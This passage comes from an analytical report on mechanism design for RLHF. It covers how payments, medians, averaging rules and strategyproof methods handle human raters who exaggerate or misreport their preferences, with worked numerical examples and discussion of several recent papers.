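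A simple version pays a rater 1 if he and a second rater agree on the same item, and deducts 1 if their answers on two different items agree. Suppose both answers are equally common and careful raters get 80% of items right. Two careful raters agree on the same item 68% of the time and on different items 50% of the time, so each expects to earn 0.18 per item. Someone who flips a coin, or always gives the same answer, expects to earn 0 (own calculation).

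In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) make such payments work for people who value money in different ways, such as those who care mostly about reaching a bonus threshold. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) model both the effort and the truthfulness of RLHF annotators. They define three properties that a good payment scheme should have and propose a scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three.

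Paying raters for agreement gives lazy ones a reason to read the responses, but the payment doesn't depend on how their answers affect the model. A rater who values always choosing the shorter response at more than 0.18 per item will do so and forgo the money. On questions of taste, a rater can even lose money by answering honestly. A careful rater who prefers the opposite of what his peers prefer agrees with them on only 32% of items, so he expects −0.18 and would be better off flipping a coin (own calculation). A developer with both lazy raters and raters who seek influence would need to pay for effort and charge for influence, and the payment for effort would have to leave raters with unusual tastes no worse off.

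### What is a model's behaviour worth?

VCG payments require people to put a price on what they want. A hospital can perhaps estimate how much time a better model would save, but people would find it much harder to say how much money a chatbot's refusal to help with insults is worth to them. The survey research behind Ghafouri and colleagues' work suggests that many people have no stable answer to such questions. Some would refuse on principle to name a sum. Procaccia (2026) proposes to treat alignment as a choice among an algorithm's effects on people's welfare, which would allow the use of standard tools from mechanism design, but somebody would still have to find out how large those effects are for each person.

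Even if everybody can name a price, rich people can name higher ones. If one wealthy person would pay 500 for a permissive model and 100 others would pay 4 each for a cautious one, the permissive model wins and the wealthy person pays 400. The others may care just as strongly but have less money. This may be acceptable when companies share the cost of a tool, but it is hard to defend when raters are supposed to represent the public, because control over the decision then goes to whoever can afford it.

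The mechanism also must not return the payments to the people whose reports determine them. In the example with options A and B, the B supporters pay 4 in total. If the system divided this money equally among all participants, the A supporter would get 1.33. He could then increase his share to 1.93 by claiming that A is worth 5.9, which would raise each B supporter's charge to 2.9 (own calculation). The system can give the money to a charity or to the developer, but a developer who keeps it profits from disagreement among its raters.

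### Collusion, billing and repeated training

VCG payments protect against individuals who lie but not against groups who lie together. Suppose A is worth 5 to one person and B is worth only 1 to each of two others. If both B supporters claim 6, B wins by 12 to 5, even though it is worth only 2 in total. Neither supporter pays anything, because B would still have won by 6 to 5 without his claim. One person with two accounts could do the same. Two separate people would have to trust each other, because if one claims 6 and the other honestly says 1, the liar pays 4 for something worth 1 to him. Accuracy scores are safer against this, since a group of experts who want raw weight can't raise their total by conspiring.

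Billing raters may well be as complicated as Hao and Duan feared. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* concedes that most RLHF systems impose no such costs, and suggests that a government could impose them through taxes or a company through adjustments to raters' pay. Adjusting pay seems workable for hired raters. A developer could pay everyone a fixed wage and subtract the charge, which preserves the incentive to be honest as long as the wage doesn't depend on the reports. But the charges would often be tiny. With 100 raters, someone whose report is 0.5 away from the others' average would owe about 0.0025 of whatever moving the label by a full point is worth to them (own calculation). Few raters seem likely to work out their best strategy over such sums, and few developers seem likely to retrain a model to calculate them.

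Finally, most of these results concern a single decision. Sun and colleagues charge each group once for one training run, but in online RLHF, the effect of a label can outlast the run. If a rater shifts the model's tone and the shift lasts through ten versions, he benefits from all ten, but a charge based only on the first version doesn't cover the other nine. The developer would have to charge him for the whole future effect, which it can't observe at the time of the charge.

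Landolt and colleagues do treat repeated decisions. Their planner alternates between asking questions, for which it pays a flat amount regardless of the answers, and acting on those answers for longer and longer periods. The gain from lying, averaged over T rounds, shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3), so making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many rounds. They assume that people's costs stay the same throughout. That may be reasonable for heating a house, but people who rate a language model may change their minds about what they want from it as they use it.

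## Medians and other rules that make exaggeration useless

Charging people for their influence makes exaggeration expensive. A system can also pool reports so that exaggeration achieves nothing. This requires no money or reference signal.

Suppose five raters have equal weight. Four want a decision of 0.4 and say so, and the fifth wants 0.7. If the system averages the reports, the decision is 0.46 when the fifth rater is honest and 0.52 when he reports 1. If it takes the median, the middle report when all five are put in order, the decision is 0.4 whether he reports 0.7 or 1 (own calculation).

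### Why a median leaves nothing to gain

The proof assumes single-peaked preferences. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) defines these as preferences over options on a line, where each person has one favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. A person may mind a decision that is too high more than one that is too low.

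Suppose four raters report 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and a fifth has yet to report. The median will be 0.4 if he reports less than 0.4, 0.5 if he reports more than 0.5, and his own report if it falls in between. He can therefore choose any point between the others' two middle reports, but he can't move either end of that range. An honest report gets him his ideal point if it lies in the range, and the nearer end if it doesn't. With single-peaked preferences, no other point in the range is better for him. The same argument works for any odd number of raters and any reports by the others, so the median is strategyproof.

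Honesty is never worse than lying under this rule, but it is often no better. A rater with an ideal point of 0.7 gets an outcome of 0.5 here whether he reports 0.7 or 1.

The median also resists manipulation by groups. To raise it, at least one person who reported a number at or below it must report a higher one, and that person wanted the decision to stay the same or fall. Any group that succeeds therefore includes someone made worse off. Moulin proved that every strategyproof rule for single-peaked preferences has this protection, according to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022). VCG payments don't have it, and both the median and VCG payments are vulnerable to fake accounts. In the opening example, the fifth rater could move the median to 0.7 by registering four more times.

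### Moulin's fixed points

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which other rules share this property. They turn out to be medians too, but with some extra numbers thrown in:

decision = median(r₁, …, rₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the n reports, and the designer fixes a₁ to aₙ₋₁ in advance. Economists call these fixed values phantom voters because they act like the reports of people who never change their minds. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, states the theorem exactly. A rule has this form if and only if it is strategyproof, treats all raters alike and is Pareto efficient. In this setting, Pareto efficiency means that the decision never falls outside the range of the raters' ideal points.

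The fixed points determine how much agreement it takes to move the decision. With five raters there are four of them (own calculations):

| Fixed points | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | The ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | The lowest report |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | The second-lowest report |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, unless all five raters are on the same side of it |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4 if two raters report 1 and three report 0 |

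Only a unanimous group can shift the default in the fourth row. The last row gives a minority some say. If two raters want 1 and three want 0, an ordinary median gives 0, whereas evenly spread fixed points give 0.4, the same as the average. Jennings and colleagues prove that the rule with evenly spread points is the only strategyproof one under which the decision always equals the share of raters at 1 when every rater is at 0 or 1. They also show that no strategyproof rule has higher expected social welfare if each rater's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and their ideal point, and ideal points are equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale.

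A designer who gives up Pareto efficiency can use n + 1 fixed points instead of n − 1. With five raters, placing three fixed points at 0.3 and three at 0.7 gives the raters' ordinary median, except that a median below 0.3 is raised to 0.3 and one above 0.7 is lowered to 0.7 (own calculation). A developer could set limits on how cautious a model is and let raters choose within them, and the raters would still have no reason to exaggerate.

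Rules that treat raters differently are also possible, but they are harder to specify. Moulin's general formula, as Weymark presents it, needs a parameter for every subset of the raters, which is 32 parameters for five raters and more than a million for twenty.

### What an average yields once everyone exaggerates

In the opening example, the fifth rater gains by exaggerating only because the other four don't respond. If they each report 0.25 while he reports 1, the average returns to 0.4 and nobody can gain by changing his report (own calculation).

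Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, found the general result for averages with any weights. Anyone whose ideal point is above the decision gains by raising his report, so in equilibrium he is already at the top of the scale. Anyone below the decision is at the bottom. The only people who might report something in between are those who get exactly what they want. This leaves one possible decision:

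decision = median(θ₁, …, θₙ, W₁, …, Wₙ₋₁)

The θs are the ideal points, ordered from highest to lowest, and Wᵢ is the combined share of the weight held by the first i people. This is again Moulin's formula, with the Wᵢ as the fixed points.

For five equal raters those points are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An average of exaggerated reports therefore gives the same decision as the evenly spread median of honest ones. A designer might as well use the median, since he would also learn what people really want, and the result would not depend on how skilfully they exaggerate. In Renault and Trannoy's example, four people with equal weight have ideal points of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The first two report 1, the others report 0, and the decision is 0.5. If the first person instead honestly reports 0.8, the decision falls to 0.45 (own calculation), so averaging penalises that person for being honest.

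The formula also shows why a rater benefits from more weight. If the fifth rater in the opening example held half the weight instead of a fifth, the equilibrium would be 0.5 instead of 0.4. But that is still below the 0.55 he would get if everybody were honest, because the other four would all report 0 (own calculation). The model assumes that raters lose nothing by exaggerating, so a reward for accuracy would make their reports less extreme.

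When everyone in a large group exaggerates, the harm is limited. Renault and Trannoy show in later work that if the average ideal point is 0.5, the equilibrium decision lies within about 0.2 of it, while the weighted median can be anywhere on the scale. In the worst case, a share y of the people want a decision of y and everyone else wants 0. The first group all report 1 and the rest report 0, so the decision is y, but the average ideal point is only y². If that average is 0.5, y is about 0.71 (own calculation).

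Averaging is useful because it gives weight to minority preferences that a median can ignore. French companies pay a training tax but choose which institution receives the money, and Renault and Trannoy point out that such schemes divide the money by a weighted average of the payers' votes. If 60% of the payers want all the money to go to one kind of school and 40% want it all to go to another, a median gives the second kind nothing.

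### Three rules in the laboratory

In *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) compared the mean and the median with a popular compromise, the trimmed mean, which discards some of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. They had 135 students at the University of Cyprus choose a number from 1 to 100 in groups of five. Each student had his own ideal number and earned 100 points minus the distance between it and the group's choice. Everyone knew the others' ideal numbers and could see their votes change on the screen for a little over 20 seconds. Each student used only one rule, in nearly all cases for 80 rounds. These are the average distances of the group's choice from three benchmarks:

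| Rule | From the equilibrium | From the result of honest votes | From the average ideal number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five votes | 4.63 | 8.45 | 8.45 |
| Mean of the middle three | 6.30 | 9.41 | 8.21 |
| Median | 2.30 | 2.30 | 11.24 |

Most votes were at one end of the scale under both kinds of mean, as the theory predicts. Under the median, votes were much closer to the students' ideal numbers, even though exaggerating would not have hurt most of them.

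The last column complicates the case for the median. Despite all the exaggeration, the mean came closer to the average of what people wanted, which matters if that average is the designer's goal. This result may not generalize, because Louis and colleagues deliberately chose sets of ideal numbers for which the three rules should give different results. Still, it shows that getting honest reports and matching the average are separate goals. People report honestly under the median, but the rule uses little of the information in their reports.

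The experiment also favoured strategic play, because participants could watch each other's answers arrive and revise their own until time ran out. People who rate a language model don't do this. Exaggeration might therefore distort an average of their ratings less, or the few raters who think to exaggerate might skew it.

### Trimming and the LIBOR scandal

Louis and colleagues prove that trimming extreme reports discourages them only if the system discards everything except the median. With any milder trimming, everyone but at most one person still reports an extreme in equilibrium.

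In one of their examples, five people have ideal points of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. If all are honest, the mean of the middle three reports is 0.35. The person at 0.85 can't raise it alone, because the system already discards his report. But if the person at 0.65 reports 1, the system discards that report and keeps the 0.85, so the result rises to about 0.417 (own calculation). A discarded report still affects which others count. Once the 0.85 report counts, the person who made it has a reason to exaggerate too, and the three lowest have a reason to report 0. In equilibrium, three people report 0 and two report 1, which gives 0.33.

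More trimming moves the equilibrium towards the median ideal point and away from the centre of the scale. This shift may be good or bad. In the published version of the study, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023) also find that trimming increases efficiency, measured by the average payoff.

The best-known failure of a trimmed mean involved LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate used in a huge volume of loans and derivatives. Each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it thought it could borrow, and the published rate was the average of the middle half of the submissions. In 2012, British and American regulators fined Barclays after finding that its derivatives traders had asked the bank's submitters for higher or lower figures to suit their trading positions. Some had also approached traders at other banks.

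Suppose sixteen banks have honest figures spaced one basis point (0.01 percentage points) apart. A bank already among the highest four can't raise the published rate at all. A bank among the lowest four can raise it by one basis point by submitting a very high figure, because the group of figures being averaged shifts up one place. On contracts covering $10 billion for three months, one basis point is worth $250,000. Trimming caps the gain, because no single submission can move the rate by more than that. But a trader with a large position will still find the capped gain well worth having, and two banks that cooperate can move the rate further than one (own calculations).

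An ordinary median would not have solved the problem. With the same sixteen figures, any bank in the lower half could raise the median by one basis point (own calculation). This is consistent with the theorem that people will honestly report their ideal points under a median. A trader who profits from every increase wants the rate to be as high as the scale allows, so he reports his ideal point honestly when he submits a very high figure. But the banks were supposed to report a fact about borrowing for LIBOR, and a median gives nobody a reason to report a fact that differs from what he wants. A median does help with public-spirited forecasters, who exaggerate when their figures are averaged but can report what they think when the median is used.

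Barclays had another motive during the financial crisis, when it submitted low figures to avoid looking short of funds. The banks' individual submissions were public, so a low figure would have had this benefit under any pooling rule.

### One median, two motives

In their 2024 paper on RLHF, Hao and Duan call the median untruthful, which seems to contradict forty years of theory. The disagreement is about what raters want, since Hao and Duan assume that each rater wants their own report to be selected as the median. They argue that all raters will therefore report the same number, which gives each an equal chance of selection and may have nothing to do with what any of them thinks.

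In the opening example, the fifth rater has no chance of being the median if he reports 0.7. If he reports 0.4 like everyone else, he has a one in five chance, assuming the system breaks ties at random. He will therefore give up his real opinion if he wants the system to pick him. If he cares about the decision instead, he has no reason to do so, because the decision is 0.4 either way (own calculation). So the median makes raters honest when they want to influence the outcome, but conformist when they want to be selected. Accuracy weighting with a proper score does roughly the reverse.

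Even raters who care only about the decision can all report the same number in equilibrium. Louis and colleagues note that this can happen with any number, because no rater can change the median alone. But these raters gain nothing by conforming, and those whose ideal numbers lie on one side of the shared number could move the median together. Louis and colleagues therefore treat these equilibria as a theoretical curiosity. In their experiment, people voting under the median rule mostly reported their own ideal numbers.

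In their 2026 paper, Hao and Duan no longer claim that the median is untruthful. They credit Moulin with showing that even groups cannot manipulate it when preferences are single-peaked, and they object only to its regret. The median does not give more weight to workers who have been accurate. Suppose one worker always knows the answer and four others always report 0.5. The median is 0.5 in every round, so regret grows by 0.25 per round and reaches 250 after 1,000 rounds. Hao and Duan's own mechanism guarantees regret of no more than about 85 over the same number of rounds if all the workers are honest (own calculations).

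This objection is fair for questions such as whether a road is congested, but weak for questions of taste, which have no reference signal. A designer could give better raters more weight in the median, but the weights then create their own incentives from one round to the next.

### When preferences do not fit on a line

Moulin's theorem offers a way around the older and more discouraging Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies when there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order. As Jennings and colleagues state it, the only strategyproof rules under which every option can win are then dictatorships, in which one person's preferences determine the outcome.

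Under the median rule, a rater with ordinary preferences can still gain by misreporting. Suppose three raters score how a model should respond to a certain request, where 0 means it refuses, 0.5 means it gives a vague partial answer, and 1 means it answers in full. One rater wants a refusal and another wants the partial answer. The third wants a full answer but prefers a refusal to a vague answer, which he considers worse than useless. If he honestly reports 1, the median is 0.5, his worst option. If he reports 0, the median is 0 and the model refuses, which he prefers (own calculation). The proof no longer applies because his preferences have two peaks.

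A model's behaviour also has many aspects, such as caution, length and tone. A system can take a separate median for each, and this stays strategyproof if what a rater wants for one aspect doesn't depend on the others. Jennings and colleagues extend their results to that case. In practice, though, these preferences will often depend on each other. For example, someone may want long answers from a cautious model, because it has to explain its refusals, but short ones from a permissive model. Using medians of estimated rewards in training raises further problems, because the raters only compare responses.

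Another rule is to pick one rater at random and do what he reports. Honesty is then best for him whatever shape his preferences have, because his report matters only if he is chosen. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the equivalent problem of where to build a facility that people want nearby. On general road networks, random selection produces an expected total distance of less than twice the minimum. A developer may still not want to let one random person decide how a model handles medical questions.

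### Strength of feeling and private knowledge

Francis Galton complained in 1907 that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness", as Louis and colleagues quote him. A median takes that power away from cranks, but also from anyone with good reason to care more than others. If three raters slightly prefer 0 and two consider anything below 1 a disaster, the median is 0. VCG payments would take the strength of these preferences into account, but they would favour the rich.

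The median can also leave outliers far from the decision. It minimises the total distance between the decision and everyone's ideal point, but the worst-off person may be twice as far away as necessary. With four people at 0.4 and one at 1, the median leaves the fifth person 0.6 away, while a decision of 0.7 would leave nobody more than 0.3 away (own calculation). Chan and colleagues report that no strategyproof rule can improve on that factor of two without using chance. The midpoint between the two extreme reports would be best for the worst-off person, but the person at either end can move it closer to his ideal point by exaggerating. A random rule reduces the factor to 1.5 in expectation. It picks the lowest and highest reports with probability one quarter each, and the midpoint otherwise.

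A median discards information, which does the most harm when the reports are evidence about a common question. If many honest raters make independent, normally distributed errors, the median of 100 reports is only about as precise as the average of 64 (own calculation). Frank Rosar compared the two rules in 2015 for committees whose members have private information and interdependent preferences, meaning that what one member knows may affect what the others should want. An average can be the better rule for such committees. Suppose three members have seen separate estimates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and all agree that the best decision is the average of the three. If they report honestly, an averaging rule gives them that decision, 0.4, so nobody has a reason to distort his estimate. A median gives 0.3, which all three like less. The usual proof that a median is strategyproof doesn't apply here,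 because each member's ideal point depends on estimates that he hasn't seen.

The advantage of averaging shrinks as the members' goals diverge. If one member wants the decision to be 0.05 higher than the evidence supports, he can get it by adding 0.15 to his estimate. Another who wants it 0.05 lower will then subtract more than that, and the two will keep exaggerating further until they reach opposite ends of the scale (own calculation). By then their reports contain no information about what either knows, and the committee would have done better with a median.

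## Training from comparisons when raters want to steer the model

People who rate language models usually say which of two responses they prefer, so the system has to infer how much they value each one. Suppose three raters compare responses A and B. The first two value A at 1 less than B, and the third values it at 1 more. If the system adds up these differences, the total is −1 and B wins. The third rater can make A win by claiming to value it at 3 more than B. If the system counts only which response each rater prefers, B wins by two votes to one however large a difference he claims.

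Now suppose A really is worth 5 more to the third rater. The honest differences add up to +3, so A gives higher social welfare, but the sign vote still picks B. Like a median, the sign vote ignores real strength of preference along with exaggeration. Adding up the reported differences is no better if all three raters claim the largest difference the system accepts, because the sum then also picks B (own calculations).

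### Exaggerating without giving a number

The system infers how strongly a rater prefers A from how often he picks it. It usually does this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of picking A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus the other response's score. The third rater can therefore exaggerate his preference by picking A, and responses like it, more consistently than he would if he answered honestly.

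*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* builds on this model. Each of k raters labels a fixed set of comparisons. His reward from a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as length or caution, and the weights are his private values. He wants the highest expected reward from the model the developer trains, and he may label as though he had different values to get it.

The paper shows that raters can manipulate two existing methods. Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates each rater's values and picks the model with the highest total reward, allowing for errors in the estimates. Suppose response A has half a unit of each of two features, and response B has 0.75 units of the first feature and none of the second. One rater values only the first feature and the other only the second, both at 1 per unit. If both label honestly, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater labels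 as though he valued the second feature at −1, A's total drops to 0.5 and B wins with 0.75. His own reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which chooses the best model for the worst-off rater.

A single rater who lies can also destroy almost all of the welfare. Suppose ten raters value response A at about 0.1 each, while an eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. B also has nearly a full unit of a feature that nobody cares about, such as a decorative layout. If the eleventh rater labels as though he valued this feature at 1, the system ranks B narrowly above A, and total welfare falls from about 1 to 0.01 (own numbers and calculation).

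This example is less alarming than it looks. The lie succeeds because the ten honest raters have such weak preferences that one person reporting the top of the scale can match their combined total. If each of them valued A at 1, the lie would fail. One liar can never impose a total loss on the others greater than the largest difference the system lets him claim, so the average loss per rater shrinks as the number of raters grows (own calculation).

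### What strategyproofness costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also proves that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. The proof turns any RLHF method into a voting rule. Candidates become responses, and voters become raters who value their first choice at 1, their second at slightly less than 1 and the rest at almost nothing. If the RLHF method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the rule must either always pick one voter's favorite among the candidates that can win or always choose between the same two candidates.

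Both kinds of rule can do very badly. If the method always picks the favourite of one rater out of ten, that response may be worth 1 to him and nothing to the other nine, even though his second choice would be worth nearly 1 to all ten. Total welfare is then about 1 instead of about 10. If the method can only choose between two responses, every rater may prefer a third.

For methods that use chance, the paper relies on a related theorem by Gibbard about lotteries. The proof has a gap, because that theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, and an RLHF method can also respond to how strongly raters feel. The limit still holds, by a shorter argument that is this report's own. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite response, values it at 0.01 and values everything else at 0. The probabilities of the ten favourites add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a probability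 of 0.1 or less. Now suppose the rater who likes that response comes to value it at 1. A strategyproof method can't make it more likely, because then he could have gained by claiming to value it at 1 when he valued it at only 0.01. Total welfare is therefore at most about 0.11, although always choosing that response would raise it to 1.

With k raters, picking one at random and using their favourite response achieves, on average, at least 1/k of the highest possible total value to the raters, as long as nobody values any response below 0 (own calculation). No strategyproof method can guarantee more.

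### A median of estimated values

The same paper proposes an algorithm that does better under extra assumptions. It is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate:

1. For each rater, find the values that make his labels most likely.
2. Around this estimate, mark out the other values that his labels do not rule out. This confidence set shrinks as he labels more comparisons.
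3. Take one set of values from each rater's confidence set, and find the median for each feature separately. Repeat this for every possible combination, which gives a whole set of medians.
4. For each possible model, find its lowest expected reward under any of these medians.
5. Train the model whose lowest reward is highest.

Steps 4 and 5, the pessimistic part, keep the developer from choosing a model that looks good only because the data contain little information about it.

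The algorithm requires that a model can set the average level of each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median value and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. In effect, the raters take a majority vote on each feature, so exaggerating a value without changing its sign has no effect. A rater who likes a feature has no reason to say he dislikes it, because that can only turn the vote against him.

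In practice, features often constrain each other. Suppose a model can't be both brief and detailed. One rater values brevity at 0.6 and detail at 0.5, a second values them at 0.2 and 0.7, and a third at 1.0 and 0.9. If all three report honestly, the median is 0.6 for brevity and 0.7 for detail, so the model gives detailed answers. If the first rater instead claims to value brevity at 1.0, its median rises to 1.0 and he gets the brief answers he prefers (own calculation). With a constraint like this, the sizes of the reported values matter again, so raters can gain by exaggerating.

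Even with a box, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. A rater who mildly likes a feature may by chance label in a way that makes him seem to dislike it, and he can reduce this risk by labelling as though he liked it more. Exaggeration of this kind doesn't weaken the paper's guarantee on welfare, because it makes the sign of his estimated value more likely to be right. With high probability, the most he can gain by misreporting is

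C · κ · √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and C is a constant that the paper doesn't specify. κ (kappa) is large if the rater's comparisons give little information about some of the features a model might have. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain. The data have to cover every model well, because a lie could lead to any of them, whereas in most RLHF theory they only need to cover the best model well.

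The bound on lost welfare has two terms:

C · √(d ln(k/δ) / k) + C · k · κ* · √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures only how well the data cover the best model. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as raters are added. The second is the cost of estimating values from noisy labels, and it grows with the number of raters. With 100 raters instead of 10, each would have to label about 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same (own calculation). The extra factor of k remains even if all the raters have identical values, when a median offers no benefit.

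The first term also depends on a doubtful step in the proof, which treats the median of many raters' values as approaching their average. This happens only if the population's median and average are equal, as in a symmetric distribution. Suppose two thirds of raters value a feature at −1 and one third at +5. The average is +1 and the median is −1 however many raters there are, so the algorithm minimises a feature that it should maximise (own calculation). It therefore fails to converge to the best model in the case from the start of this section, where a minority cares much more than the majority.

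### Describing a model by its impact

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that raters value features linearly, but they don't need a box. They treat the use of a model as a long series of queries, each a choice between two responses. Let Δ be the list of differences in features between the first response and the second, and let p be the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact is

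the average over all queries of (p − 1/2) × Δ

This list gives how much of each feature the model delivers compared with a coin flip. A rater's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the value he places on that feature.

In an example with two features, brevity and caution, queries A and B are equally common. In query A, the first response is 1 unit briefer than the second and equally cautious. In query B, it is 1 unit briefer and 1 unit less cautious. If the model picks the first response 80% of the time in query A and 40% in query B, its impact is 0.10 for brevity and 0.05 for caution. A rater who values brevity at 2 and caution at 1 gets 2 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.25 (own calculation).

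A model's parameters are hard to optimise directly because welfare depends on them in a complicated way. But welfare is linear in the impact, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts form a convex set with flat sides. Each impact inside this set comes from exactly one model, apart from differences in parameters that no query reveals. The developer can therefore choose an impact first and then find the model that produces it.

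It also follows that a method is strategyproof exactly when it works as if each rater always got his favourite from a menu of possible impacts that depends only on the others' reports. Under the ordinary median, for example, the menu is the range between the others' two middle reports. This description doesn't provide a list of all strategyproof methods, and finding such a list is a long-standing open problem even for lotteries over a few options.

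### Voting on each query

One large family of strategyproof methods takes a separate vote on each query. The system infers from each rater's report which response he would choose and ignores how strongly he prefers it. It can combine the votes by any rule that follows a unanimous vote and under which an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely. A rater can't gain on one query by voting against his preference on another, because the votes are separate and his welfare is the average over all queries. He therefore does best by reporting honestly on every query.

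Majority rule belongs to this family. So does a rule that picks each response with a probability equal to its share of the votes. That rule has the same expected impact as drawing one rater at random and deploying that rater's ideal model, which economists call a random dictatorship. The designer can give some raters a higher chance of being drawn than others, as long as those chances do not depend on what anyone reports.

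A literal random dictatorship needs a separate model for each rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can have the same expected impact, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Its answers vary, but on average they contain the same features as answers from the random dictatorship. Every rater is as well off on average as under the random dictatorship, although the single model may answer a particular query differently.

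A random dictatorship can be very inefficient. Suppose the earlier raters, with differences of −1, −1 and +5, each value their less preferred response at 0. It then picks A a third of the time and gives an expected total of 3, while a coin flip would give 3.5 and always picking A would give 5 (own calculation). Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin flip, so by their measure the method does harm here. With this baseline, they prove that a random dictatorship may achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. If welfare is instead measured from zero and all values are positive, the method guarantees at least 1/k of the best possible welfare.

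Their proof uses a slightly different case. Suppose three raters value a divisive feature at +2, −1 and −1, so their values cancel out, and all value a second feature at 0.1. If every pair of responses differs by a full unit in both features, each rater votes based on the divisive one. If the response with more of the divisive feature has more of the second feature in half the pairs and less in the other half, the lottery is no better than a coin flip, although everyone wants more of the second feature (own calculation).

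### Four sets of real preferences

To see how large the loss is in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's values from four existing sets of choices. Participants had chosen which patient should get a kidney, which recipient should get donated food, which group to save in a trolley problem (from the Moral Machine project), or which language model response they preferred. The language model responses came from the Community Alignment dataset, which covers five countries, and the analysis used the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 comparisons. A language model turned these responses into numbers, which the researchers reduced to 15 interpretable features.

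The table shows how far total welfare under a random dictatorship with equal chances would fall short of the best possible total. We calculated the average majorities from the published margins.

| Choices about | Average majority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 83% | 15.7% |
| Responses from language models | 80% | 26.0% |
| Donated food | 76% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 70.5% | 41.8% |

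The losses are smaller where people agree more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly disagreed about how much a feature mattered, while in the other two datasets they often disagreed about whether it was good or bad. Under the random dictatorship, some language model annotators were worse off than with a coin flip, but this was also true under the model with the highest total welfare. When choices were close to deterministic, welfare varied less between people under the random dictatorship than under the other main methods.

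These percentages depend on how well the researchers estimated people's values. In a separate test, a linear model predicted 74.5% of the annotators' held-out choices between responses. For trolley problems it predicted only 60.1%, and its probabilities were so overconfident that their logarithmic score was worse than that of a constant 50% forecast. The 41.8% loss is therefore uncertain.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the random dictatorship, because the best possible total assumes that everyone reports honestly to a system that adds up their values. Nobody in these datasets was trying to steer a system, so the results show how much value is lost by preventing exaggeration but not how much would be lost to exaggeration itself.

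Wojtowicz and colleagues also design models that maximise total welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum. In the language-model data this removed the worst outcomes, and most of the loss in total welfare came from protecting a few people. They don't claim that the method is strategyproof, and because it still adds up reported values, people can gain by exaggerating theirs.

### Pooled labels and the Borda count

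Ordinary RLHF fits a single reward model to everyone's labels, ignoring who gave which label, rather than taking medians or drawing lotteries. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell pointed out that this amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by how often it beats the alternatives.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a reward model ranks responses to a prompt by their real win rates if it can assign any score to each response and has unlimited data. Training adjusts a response's score until the model's average prediction of how often it wins equals how often it really wins. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so it also has a higher real one. The paper traces the underlying equation back to Zermelo.

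The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. Its result also depends on which responses are compared. Suppose two raters rank four responses A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, C, D, A. If each rater compares every pair, B wins seven of its nine comparisons and A wins six. B gets the highest score, although two of the three raters prefer A to B (own calculation).

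Siththaranjan and colleagues' result gave reason to expect manipulation, because the Borda count is easy to manipulate. In this example, one of the raters who prefer A can claim that C and D are also better than B. B then wins only five comparisons, and A has the highest score.

### When is pooled RLHF strategyproof?

Wojtowicz and colleagues nevertheless prove that pooled RLHF can be strategyproof. They start from the same kind of equation as the Borda result. Training stops when the model's choices contain, on average, as much of each feature as the raters' choices do, so the model has the same impact as a system that answers each query by asking a randomly chosen rater. If raters always pick the response they prefer, this system amounts to a vote on each query, so they have no reason to lie.

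*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reaches the opposite conclusion, but the two results don't contradict each other, because they assume different systems. The methods in that paper estimate each rater's values separately and then combine them, so a rater who seems to care a hundred times as much can have a hundred times the effect. With pooled labels, the most a rater can do on any comparison is give the same answer every time. The strategyproof result also requires several conditions:

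| | Honesty is best | Misreporting can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | An honest rater always picks the response he prefers | An honest rater picks it more often the more he prefers it |
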